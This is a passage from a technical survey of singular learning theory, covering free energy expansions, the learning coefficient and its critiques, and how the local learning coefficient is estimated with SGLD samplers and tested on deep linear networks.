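The posterior balances the loss $0.82\,n/w$ against the prior's penalty of $w^2/2$, so it concentrates near $w = (0.82n)^{1/3}$ and the free energy grows like $1.3\,n^{2/3}$. At $n = 10{,}000$ that is about 610 nats, compared with a penalty of $\frac12\log n$, or 4.6 nats, for a regular model with one parameter. The expected generalisation error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $1/n$. If the prior has a heavier tail, with density falling like $1/w^2$, the prior probability of weights whose expected loss per example is within $\varepsilon$ of its infimum is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the free energy grows only like $\log n$.

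Requiring $|w|\le1{,}000$ would restore the assumption, and the best weight would then be 1,000. But under the normal prior, the posterior would reach that weight only after about 1.2 billion examples, and until then the free energy would grow as if the weight were unbounded. Noisy labels are a better remedy. For instance, if the true probability of label 1 is $\sigma(2x)$, the best weight is 2, and very large weights contribute almost nothing to the marginal likelihood.

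## Does the expansion hold when a network has more parameters than data?

Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed model as the number of examples $n$ grows without limit. But engineers tend to enlarge networks as they collect more data, and many networks have more parameters than training examples. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) objects that criteria derived from Watanabe's theory assume large data and small models. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) says that a fixed number of parameters with growing data is "no longer a valid assumption", but adds that large language models often have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly.

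### A constant that grows with the model

The remainder in Watanabe's expansion stays bounded as $n$ grows, but the theorem puts no limit on its size as the model grows. Linear regression is enough to show the problem. Let the model predict $w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x$ consists of $d$ independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Give each weight a normal prior with variance $1/d$, which keeps typical outputs at about the same size for every $d$. If the true output is pure noise, then $K(w) = \frac12|w|^2$ and the integral splits into $d$ equal factors:

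$$-\log\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}\,dw = \frac d2\log\left(1+\frac nd\right).$$

This calculation ignores noise, which can only lower the average free energy. The model is regular, so the leading term of Watanabe's expansion is $\frac d2\log n$. With 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, the integral gives 48 nats and the leading term gives 2,303. With a million examples, the integral gives 3,454 nats and the leading term 6,908. As $n$ grows, the gap approaches $\frac d2\log d$, or about 3,454 nats. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds $d$ fixed and so treats the gap as a constant. But even with 20 examples per parameter, the leading term is more than three times the value of the integral.

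While $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the penalty is about $n/2$, so it grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\log n$. The posterior also stays almost as wide as the prior. After 100 examples, the variance of each weight has fallen only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,100. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) uses this point against explanations that rely on singularities, because with limited data the posterior covers a substantial volume even in a nonsingular model.

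### Almost singular models

Limited data can also make a regular model behave like a singular one. The two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ had a learning coefficient of ½ because its best parameters form two crossing lines. Now give it two more inputs and let it compute $abx_1 + ax_2 + bx_3$. The inputs are independent with mean 0, and their mean squares are 2 for $x_1$ and $2\delta$ for the other two, where $\delta$ is small. If the true output is again pure noise,

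$$K(a,b) = a^2b^2 + \delta(a^2+b^2).$$

For any positive $\delta$, the origin is the only optimal parameter, and the Hessian there is $2\delta$ times the identity matrix. The model is therefore regular, with $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. But the old valleys remain, and their floors slope only slightly towards the origin.

The slope starts to matter when $n$ is around $1/\delta$. The excess loss at the far end of a valley is $\delta$, so the posterior then begins to leave that end. Regular behaviour requires a much larger $n$, because the posterior must fill a round bowl in which $\delta(a^2+b^2)$ is about $1/n$ and the $a^2b^2$ term is negligible. Inside that bowl, $a^2b^2$ can be as large as $1/(4n^2\delta^2)$, which is negligible compared with $1/n$ only if $n$ is well above $1/\delta^2$.

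For $\delta = 0.001$, that means well over a million examples. The table shows the free energy minus $nL_n(w_0)$, with a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$ and no noise. The growth rate is the increase in free energy per unit of $\log n$ and should approach $\lambda$. The last two columns are for the exactly singular model and the full Laplace formula, which is $\log(4n\delta/\pi)$ here.

| n | Free energy, δ = 0.001 | Growth rate | Free energy, δ = 0 | Laplace formula, δ = 0.001 |
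|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.23 | −2.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 2.08 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.73 | 0.68 | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| 100,000 | 5.38 | 0.77 | 3.97 | 4.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.30 | 0.90 | 4.96 | 7.15 |
| 10,000,000 | 9.47 | 0.98 | 5.98 | 9.45 |

The growth rate is closer to ½ than to 1 until about 70,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the true value is 3.7 nats. With the correct coefficient, $\lambda\log n$ is 9.2 nats, while the expansion for the wrong model, $\frac12\log n - \log\log n$, is much closer at 2.4 nats.

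Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied the related case in which the true function lies near a singularity. Their network computes $\sum_j ab_j e_j(x)$ with $N$ fixed functions $e_j$. If the true function is zero, the Bayesian generalisation error is about $1/(2n)$. They then set the true function's divergence from zero to $c/n$, so that it stayed equally hard to distinguish from zero as $n$ grew. As $c$ increases, the coefficient of $1/n$ moves continuously from ½ to $N/2$, the value for an ordinary linear model with $N$ coefficients. If $N$ is four or more, the coefficient stays below $N/2$, so a nearby singularity still improves prediction. If $N$ is two or three, the coefficient rises slightly above $N/2$ for some values of $c$.

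They also compared this network with a model that always predicts zero, and again the model with the lower free energy can be the worse predictor. However large $c$ is, the zero model has the lower free energy once $n$ is large enough, but its error is $c/n$, so it predicts worse than the network when $c$ is large.

### Vaintrob's critique

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks are usually outside the range where Watanabe's expansion is accurate. (SLT is singular learning theory, the usual name for Watanabe's theory.) He accepts that the expansion becomes exact for any fixed network with enough data, but argues that the amount of data needed could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

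His second objection is that exact degeneracy is fragile. Researchers usually find $\lambda$ for an idealised version of a network, and almost any small change to its loss function removes the degeneracy, as the $\delta$ term does above. The idealised coefficient is then the wrong limit, however close the two loss functions are. Vaintrob grants that neither objection is strong by itself, since worst cases are often rare in practice, so he gives two examples in which he thinks the expansion fails.

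In matrix factorisation, two trainable matrices multiply to approximate a target matrix, roughly as in low-rank adaptation. The learning coefficient depends on the target's rank, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. (These measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and are unrelated to singular models.) To use the formula, we need a clear gap between large singular values and zeros. Vaintrob reports that in the weight matrices of real networks, the $i$th largest singular value is instead roughly $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

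Such a power law has no natural cutoff for the rank. The smallest singular value that can be distinguished from zero with $n$ examples shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, four times as much data therefore makes $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7, times as many singular values distinguishable, until all of them are. Until then, the apparent rank keeps changing, and no single $\lambda$ describes how the free energy grows. Vaintrob says that the expansion fails to give even the right power law in $n$, but he leaves out most of the calculation. Wilson and colleagues give his premise some support by describing power-law tails as a common finding in trained weight matrices. However, those tails concern the largest values, and his argument depends on the bulk.

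His other example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, which treats the neurons of a wide network as independent draws from one distribution. In that analysis, each neuron's weights stay spread over a fixed distribution instead of settling near a best value. Each neuron adds a fixed amount to the effective number of parameters, given by an integral over that distribution. Watanabe's $\lambda$ is always rational and this amount generally is not, though no measurement could detect the difference. The spread of the weights matters more, because the expansion assumes that the posterior shrinks towards the best parameters. Vaintrob says that, in an idealised setting, the mean-field prediction holds until the number of examples is exponential in the number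 of neurons.

### Exact symmetries and measured coefficients

Some degeneracies, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, are exact for any data. Vaintrob allows for such symmetries but considers their effect small, and the earlier count of redundant directions in ReLU networks supports this. Larger redundancies, such as those of a unit with zero outgoing weight, are also exact, but they change $\lambda$ only if the best parameters lie where these redundancies occur. This can happen with symmetric data, as when the two-weight network was fitted to $x^2$. With ordinary data, the best parameters may be near such settings, but we should not expect them to be exactly there.

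Approximate degeneracy may be enough. With $n$ examples, the posterior hardly distinguishes parameters whose losses differ by much less than $1/n$, so a degeneracy that holds to within $1/n$ has almost the same effect as an exact one. In the table above, the growth rate of 0.68 measured at 10,000 examples is more useful at that sample size than the true $\lambda$ of 1. Estimators of the local learning coefficient, such as the one in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), also work at a finite $n$ and so pick up near-degeneracy.

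Vaintrob agrees that such measurements are informative. He and Nina Panickssery found that one of them tracked the description length of the algorithms that networks learned for modular addition. But he objects to treating the measurements as evidence for an expansion around a singularity, and would prefer to give them names from physics, such as heat capacity. This part of the dispute is mostly about interpretation, since both sides would make the same measurements.

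Researchers disagree about which terms of the free energy matter by the time a network generalises. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but the first has a learning coefficient $\lambda$ that is lower by 10 and a constant term that is higher by 100 nats. The first has the lower free energy only when $10\log n$ exceeds 100, which takes about 22,000 examples. If networks already generalise well with 5,000, $\lambda$ does not explain why. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies Watanabe's theory to learning programs, acknowledges that the constant and $\log\log n$ terms can compete with the leading terms.

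Defenders of the theory reply that this doubt applies to every asymptotic expansion, including the Laplace approximation, and that experiments have to show how large $n$ must be. Sceptics answer that we can also estimate the neglected terms or solve particular cases. They expect networks with far more parameters than data to generalise before the $\lambda\log n$ term dominates. This expectation is a guess, though the linear example shows how it could be true.

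The theory has better support in small models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes how the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another at a critical sample size, when a lower loss starts to outweigh a higher learning coefficient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats such results as verifying the theory, but only for Bayesian learning in small models.

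### Exact evidence for deep linear networks

We can avoid the expansion for deep linear networks with one output and no more training examples than input dimensions. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives an exact formula for their marginal likelihood. The formula holds for every depth and width, and for every data set whose input vectors are linearly independent. It assumes that the weights have independent normal priors and that the posterior contains only networks that fit the training data perfectly.

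A linear network computes $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the product of its weight matrices. The training data fix $\theta$ in the directions that the training inputs span. The likelihood is flat in all other directions, so only the prior matters there. With no hidden layers, the parts of $\theta$ in these two sets of directions are independent under the prior, so the data give no information about the part they don't fix. With hidden layers, the two parts are dependent because they share the weights after the first layer. If $\theta$ is unusually large in the directions the data fix, it is probably large in the others too.

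Hanin and Zlokapa then let the number of examples $n$, the width $N$ and the number of hidden layers $L$ grow together, with $N$ growing fastest. The marginal likelihood then depends on depth and width only through the effective depth $D = Ln/N$. Let $\nu$ be the squared length of $\theta$ as estimated from the training data, where the prior expects 1. In unseen directions, the variance of the predictions is proportional to $\nu/(1+t)$, where $t$ solves

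$$\nu = (1+t)\,e^{Dt},$$

and the part of the free energy that depends on $D$ is

$$\frac n2\left[t - \log(1+t) + \tfrac12Dt^2\right].$$

With $\nu = 4$ and 1,000 examples, the leading terms give:

| Effective depth | Variance in unseen directions (prior = 1) | Free energy above its minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 807 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 266 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 44 |
| infinite | 4.0 | 0 |

More layers and more data have the same effect on $D$, and the differences in free energy between depths are proportional to $n$. These leading terms contain no learning coefficient or $\log n$, unlike the results for deep linear networks of fixed size with unlimited data.

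Hanin and Zlokapa present this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. The reason is narrow, because the network learns nothing about the unseen directions except the overall size of $\theta$. At every depth, the average prediction is that of the shortest $\theta$ that fits the data, so depth improves the stated uncertainty but does not change the squared error of the average prediction. A shallow network does equally well if we set the prior's variance by maximising the marginal likelihood. The interpolating information criterion also assumes a perfect fit, but it is an approximation meant for nonlinear networks as well.

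### Bounds for a finite number of examples

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* keeps the learning coefficient but replaces the limit with a guarantee at finite $n$. Write $R(w)$ for the expected loss at $w$ in excess of the minimum. The main assumption is a stronger version of relatively finite variance, in which a constant $c$ limits the random fluctuations of the excess loss relative to its mean. Then, for a small enough inverse temperature $\beta$, the average of $R(w)$ over the tempered posterior is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, at most

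$$\frac{2}{(1-\beta c/2)\,\beta n}\left[-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-\kappa nR(w)}\,dw + \log\frac2\eta\right], \qquad \kappa = \frac\beta2\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{2}\right).$$

The proof bounds the average training loss and the average expected loss each by the other, which removes the random training loss from the integral. The bound holds at any $n$, even with more parameters than examples. Because it contains the whole integral rather than an expansion of it, it would also follow the gradual change from singular to regular behaviour in the table for $\delta = 0.001$.

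A second step introduces the learning coefficient $\lambda$ by replacing the integral's negative logarithm with $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. This constant doesn't depend on $n$ but does depend on the model, so the same difficulty arises as in the linear example.

The paper's application to matrix completion, which means recovering a matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries, shows how much this matters. Take a 100 × 100 matrix of true rank 1 with entries between −1 and 1, noise of variance 1, and a model that allows rank 5. The model has 1,000 parameters, and $\lambda$ is 295.5, well below half that number. With 10,000 observations, $\lambda\log n$ is about 2,700 nats. For a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix of true rank $r$ and a model of rank $H$, the paper gives the constant only up to an unspecified factor, as $H^2(d_1+d_2)\log\big(rd_1d_2(1+c)\big)$, which is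 about 64,000 here.

The bound would be too loose even without the constant. The assumptions give $c = 36$, and the best choice of $\beta$ makes the factor in front of the brackets $144/n$. With 10,000 observations, the $\lambda\log n$ term alone contributes about 39 to the bound on the mean squared error, although the error can't exceed 4 for entries in this range. The term's contribution drops below 4 only after about 125,000 observations. The result confirms that $\lambda$ controls the growth with $n$, but it gives no useful guarantee at this size.

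### Learning capacity

A third approach measures an effective number of parameters at each sample size. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treated the sample size as an inverse temperature and defined a "learning capacity" by analogy with heat capacity. If $U(n)$ is the expected loss on the next example, the learning capacity is

$$C(n) = -n^2\,\frac{dU}{dn}.$$

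When the loss follows Watanabe's formula, $U(n) = L_0 + \lambda/n$, the learning capacity $C(n)$ equals $\lambda$. At smaller $n$, it can be very different from $\lambda$. For the linear regression penalty above, it is $\frac d2\big(\frac{n}{n+d}\big)^2$. With 1,000 parameters, this is 4 at 100 examples, 125 at 1,000 and 490 at 100,000, and it approaches 500 as $n$ grows.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari estimated it for real networks in *Learning Capacity* (2023). At each of about 15 sample sizes, they trained 100 networks from different starting points on different subsets of the data, and measured the average loss on held-out data. They then fitted a smooth curve to these losses and took its slope. The table gives the results at the largest sample size for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and text (WikiText-2).

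| Network | Data | Parameters | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| All-CNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
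| LSTM (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

The learning capacity was below two per cent of the parameter count in every case. For most networks it levelled off at both small and large $n$. With few examples, different networks trained on the same data had the same capacity, so more data would help more than a new architecture. Once the capacity levels off at large $n$, the excess loss shrinks like $1/n$ and a better architecture becomes more worthwhile.

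Chen and colleagues also propose choosing the network with the smaller learning capacity, but their evidence is mixed. In the table, the rule picks the better network only for MNIST, where the uncertainties are nearly as large as the estimates. Averaged over sample sizes, the rank correlation between learning capacity and test loss was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for WikiText-2.

These estimates use the average loss of separately trained networks, whereas the free energy involves the loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution. When Chen and colleagues instead sampled weights by Langevin dynamics, the learning capacities were much higher, though still far below the parameter counts.

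## How is the free energy estimated around one trained network?

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes a whole model, together with its prior and the true distribution. If we train the same architecture twice on the same data and reach two different solutions, $\lambda$ is the same for both, even if one generalises much better. To tell them apart, we need a free energy for the part of parameter space that each run reached.

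### The local free energy

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $L(w)$, and let $B$ be a ball around $w^*$ in which no parameter has a lower expected loss. The local free energy is the usual integral restricted to the ball:

$$F_n(B) = -\log\int_B \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw .$$

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined in the same way as $\lambda$, but from the volume of parameters in $B$ whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda(w^*)}$, and the exponent $\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC. Halving $\varepsilon$ shrinks the volume by a factor of about $2^{\lambda(w^*)}$, so the LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution twice as accurately in loss.

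*The Local Learning Coefficient*, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, treats the ball as a parameter space of its own and applies Watanabe's theorem to it. If his assumptions hold inside the ball, and no equally good parameter there has a smaller LLC, the local free energy has the same expansion as the full one, with $w^*$ in place of $w_0$ and the local coefficient and multiplicity in place of the global ones. To leading order,

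$$F_n(B) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n .$$

The parameter $w^*$ need not be a global optimum. The global $\lambda$ equals the smallest LLC at any global optimum.

Parameters that compute the same function can have different LLCs. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) work out a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, where the true map has rank 1. One hidden unit is enough, so the other is spare. The LLC is 7 if the spare unit's incoming weights are zero, and 10.5 if its outgoing weights are zero instead. The values differ because three incoming weights have to stay near zero in the first case and ten outgoing weights in the second, apart from changes that the other unit can cancel.

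A low LLC also doesn't mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight between 0 and 1,

$$f(x) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the truth is the identity, the best weight is 1 and the LLC is ½. If the truth is the lookup table, the best weight is 0 and the LLC is only 1/16, because $w^8$ hardly changes near zero. The LLC measures how precisely this particular model must set its weights. For neural networks it may also reflect how complicated the function is, but Lau and colleagues offer that only as a possibility.

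Unlike older measures of flatness based on the Hessian, the LLC stays the same when we rescale the weights of a ReLU unit in a way that changes the curvature but not the function. This is an advantage of the LLC, and it holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches small volumes near $w^*$ by factors that lie between two positive constants, so it cannot change the volume-scaling exponent that defines the LLC.

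### Regions that compete

If we divide the parameter space into regions $W_1, \dots, W_k$, the marginal likelihood is the sum of the integrals over the regions. In terms of free energy,

$$F_n = -\log\sum_{j=1}^k e^{-F_n(W_j)} ,$$

and the posterior probability of region $j$ is $e^{F_n - F_n(W_j)}$. A region whose local free energy is 5 nats higher than another's has less than one per cent of the other's posterior mass. With a moderate number of regions, the full free energy is therefore close to the lowest local one.

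Each region has its own loss and its own LLC, and the balance between them changes with the amount of data. Suppose that one region contains a complex solution with loss 0.500 and LLC 50, and another contains a simpler solution with loss 0.501 and LLC 10. Using only the terms $nL + \lambda\log n$, we get:

| n | Complex solution (nats) | Simpler solution (nats) | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
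| 10,000 | 5,461 | 5,102 | simpler, by 358 |
| 100,000 | 50,576 | 50,215 | simpler, by 361 |
| 527,000 | 264,159 | 264,159 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 500,691 | 501,138 | complex, by 447 |

The simpler solution has the lower free energy until $0.001n$ exceeds $40\log n$, at about 527,000 examples. The posterior then moves quickly to the complex solution. Near the crossover, each additional 1,100 examples shift the free energy difference by one nat, so about 5,000 examples take the odds in favour of the complex solution from even to 100 to 1.

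The location of the crossover is much less certain than its sharpness. If the neglected constant terms of the two regions differ by 100 nats, the crossover moves by about 100,000 examples. The training losses also fluctuate around 0.500 and 0.501. If the log-likelihood ratio between the two solutions has a standard deviation of 0.1 per example, its sum over 527,000 examples has a standard deviation of 73 nats, enough to move the crossover by nearly 80,000 examples.

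The local free energy is never lower than the full one, and the gap can be large because a network has many equivalent copies. In the tanh network with ten hidden units, about 3.7 billion weight settings produce the same typical function. If their neighbourhoods are all separate and contribute equally, the local free energy around any one of them exceeds the full free energy by at least 22 nats. This gap cancels when we compare two typical solutions of the same architecture, but not solutions of different architectures.

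### Free energy from a single temperature

Computers can draw samples from a posterior, which gives us averages over it, but the free energy is the logarithm of an integral and not an average. Watanabe found a way to get one from the other. Let

$$A(\beta) = -\log\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\,dw$$

be the free energy at inverse temperature $\beta$. It is zero at $\beta = 0$ and equals $F_n$ at $\beta = 1$. Its derivative is $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]$, the average of the total training loss over the tempered posterior, so

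$$F_n = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta .$$

We could estimate $F_n$ by sampling at many temperatures and adding up the results, but this takes a lot of computation. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $\beta$ is minus the variance of the loss, so the average falls as $\beta$ rises. It therefore equals $F_n$ at exactly one value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

Watanabe's expansion gives the approximate location of that temperature. At inverse temperature $\beta$, the data count for only $\beta n$ examples in the complexity term, so $A(\beta) \approx \beta nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log(\beta n)$. Taking the derivative gives

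$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)] \approx nL_n(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} .$$

This matches the free energy, $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, when $\beta = 1/\log n$. The average at that temperature is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC:

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n} .$$

With a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.072. We don't need to know $\lambda$ or the true distribution.

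Watanabe proved that WBIC and the free energy share their two leading terms under the same assumptions as his expansion. The remaining error includes a random term of order $\sqrt{\lambda\log n}$. For a realisable truth with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and a million examples, this term has a standard deviation of at most about 83 nats, compared with a complexity penalty of 13,800 nats. The error is a small percentage of the penalty, but WBIC could easily misorder two models whose free energies differ by 20 nats. The random term vanishes in some models, including regular models and reduced-rank regression.

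WBIC also lacks the $\log\log n$ term in the free energy. For the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ with a million examples and no noise, WBIC gives a complexity penalty of 5.86 nats, while the exact value is 4.96.

Watanabe tested the method on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 examples each and compared models that allowed ranks from 1 to 6. WBIC was lowest for rank 3 every time. He also estimated $\lambda$ from the average losses at two temperatures,

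$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[nL_n(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[nL_n(w)]}{1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2} ,$$

in which the unknown $nL_n(w_0)$ cancels:

| Rank allowed | λ in theory | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

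The averages are all within three per cent of the theory, though the largest of these models has only 72 parameters.

### The estimator for a trained network

To apply this to one solution, Lau and colleagues start from the local expansion. They ignore the smaller terms and solve for the LLC, which gives $(F_n(B) - nL_n(w^*))/\log n$. Nobody can compute $F_n(B)$ directly for a network, and keeping a sampler inside a ball with a hard edge is awkward.

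They therefore replace the ball with a Gaussian pull towards $w^*$. The sampler draws from the distribution proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\beta nL_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\,\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

where a larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to $w^*$. They then replace the local free energy with WBIC computed under this distribution. Since $\beta = 1/\log n$, dividing by $\log n$ is the same as multiplying by $\beta$, and the estimator becomes

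$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big) .$$

The estimator measures how much the training loss rises, on average, when the weights vary around the solution. If moving the weights in many directions hardly changes the loss, the rise is small and so is the estimate.

The Gaussian pull leaves a gap in the theory. Lau and colleagues show that the local WBIC matches the free energy of the Gaussian version, but they only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of $\gamma$.

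A quadratic loss shows what $\gamma$ does. If the training loss near $w^*$ has curvatures $h_1, \dots, h_d$ in separate directions, the average is a Gaussian integral and the estimator is exactly

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{h_i}{h_i + \gamma/(n\beta)} .$$

A direction counts for almost ½ if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and for almost nothing if its curvature is far below. The sum is the "effective number of parameters" that MacKay used in his work on neural networks. With 50,000 examples, the threshold is 0.0002 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.02 for $\gamma = 100$, so the estimate for a real network depends on $\gamma$ whenever many of the network's curvatures lie between two such thresholds.

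Sampling is the expensive step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of Langevin dynamics that computes each gradient from a small random batch of the data. Starting from $w^*$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac s2\Big[-\beta n\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \sqrt s\,\xi ,$$

where $s$ is the step size, $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the log loss on the batch, and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back to $w^*$, and the noise spreads them out. After discarding the early steps, we average the batch losses, which the sampler has computed anyway. Each step costs about as much as one step of training.

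### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the only large networks whose learning coefficients mathematicians can calculate exactly, so they are the natural test of the estimates. Lau and colleagues generated random networks at six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with around 100 at most sizes and 54 at the largest. They created noiseless data from each network and ran the sampler for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, using only the last tenth. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, and were about as accurate at trained solutions as at the true parameters.

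This test was imperfect because Lau and colleagues had no formula for the LLC at the points they had chosen. They compared their estimates with the global $\lambda$ instead, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at those points.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing parameters with exactly known LLCs. Some were the most degenerate solutions of their network, where the LLC equals the global $\lambda$. Others were more typical solutions, for which they calculated the LLC from the ranks of products of successive weight matrices. That calculation is slow, so they could use typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, compared with 100 million for the most degenerate solutions.

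They compared five samplers and found that SGLD with RMSProp scaling, which adjusts the step size for each weight based on the recent size of its gradient, worked best for large networks. Every sampler could give the right answer on average at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. The scaled version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by LLC more reliably. Ranking matters because researchers usually focus more on how the LLC changes during training than on its absolute value.

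The errors also depended on the type of solution. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp version overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. At this size, two samplers that use momentum did best overall. The best sampler may therefore depend on the size of the network.

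No theorem explains why any of these samplers works here. Existing guarantees for SGLD assume, in some form, that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption holds only for a single layer. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, the simpler full-batch version of SGLD can diverge.

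Deep linear networks are also an easy test for a sampler in one respect. Their LLC is always half the number of independent constraints that define the set of best parameters near the point, while in other models it can be lower. For the loss $a^2b^4$, the best parameters near the origin satisfy the single constraint $ab = 0$, so the same rule would give ½, but the LLC at the origin is ¼. Passing the linear test therefore doesn't show that a sampler can detect this stronger kind of degeneracy.

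### Problems in practice

Nonlinear networks almost never have a known answer to compare with, so Lau and colleagues checked instead that the estimates were reasonable. In a small ReLU network, estimates from SGLD agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits, the estimates were around 1,000 and varied little over 80 training runs. A training method designed to find regions of low local free energy produced lower estimates than ordinary training. Estimates were also lower in image networks trained with settings that improved test accuracy.

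These checks support using the LLC to compare similar networks, but they can't show that the estimated values are right. The estimates used $\gamma = 1$ for the small ReLU network and $\gamma = 100$ for the digit network. For a language model with 3.4 million parameters, $\beta$ was set to $1/\log 100$, although the model had trained on about five million sequences. Estimates made with such different settings are not on a common scale.

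The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't move far enough in the available time and the estimate is too low. Numerical errors from too large a step size inflate the estimate or make it infinite. Lau and colleagues recommend checking how often a more accurate sampler would accept the proposed steps, and aiming for an acceptance rate of 90 to 95 per cent. They advise increasing the step size when acceptance is lower than this, which must be a mistake, since larger steps make the errors worse. They also recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising.

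Hitchcock and Hoogland found that, in a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. The RMSProp version failed visibly when its steps were too large, which makes it easier to tune.

Negative estimates are another common problem. The true LLC of a minimum is positive, but the estimate is negative whenever the average loss of the samples is lower than the loss at $w^*$. This happens when training stopped before reaching a minimum, or when the sampler drifts into a nearby region of lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull towards $w^*$ can each prevent it. However, small steps and short runs may leave the neighbourhood unexplored, and a strong pull can stop the samples from reflecting the shape of the loss at all.

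### The Hessian and the covering number

Muta and Imaizumi relate the LLC to two older measures of complexity. One is the rank of the Hessian of the expected loss, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves quadratically. They proved that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss,

$$\operatorname{rank}\nabla^2 L(w^*) \le 2\lambda(w^*) .$$

The proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a sum of squares in $r$ directions, where $r$ is the rank, plus a nonnegative remainder in the other directions. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the set of near-optimal parameters, so it cannot raise the learning coefficient. The remaining sum of squares has coefficient $r/2$, so the original coefficient is at least $r/2$.

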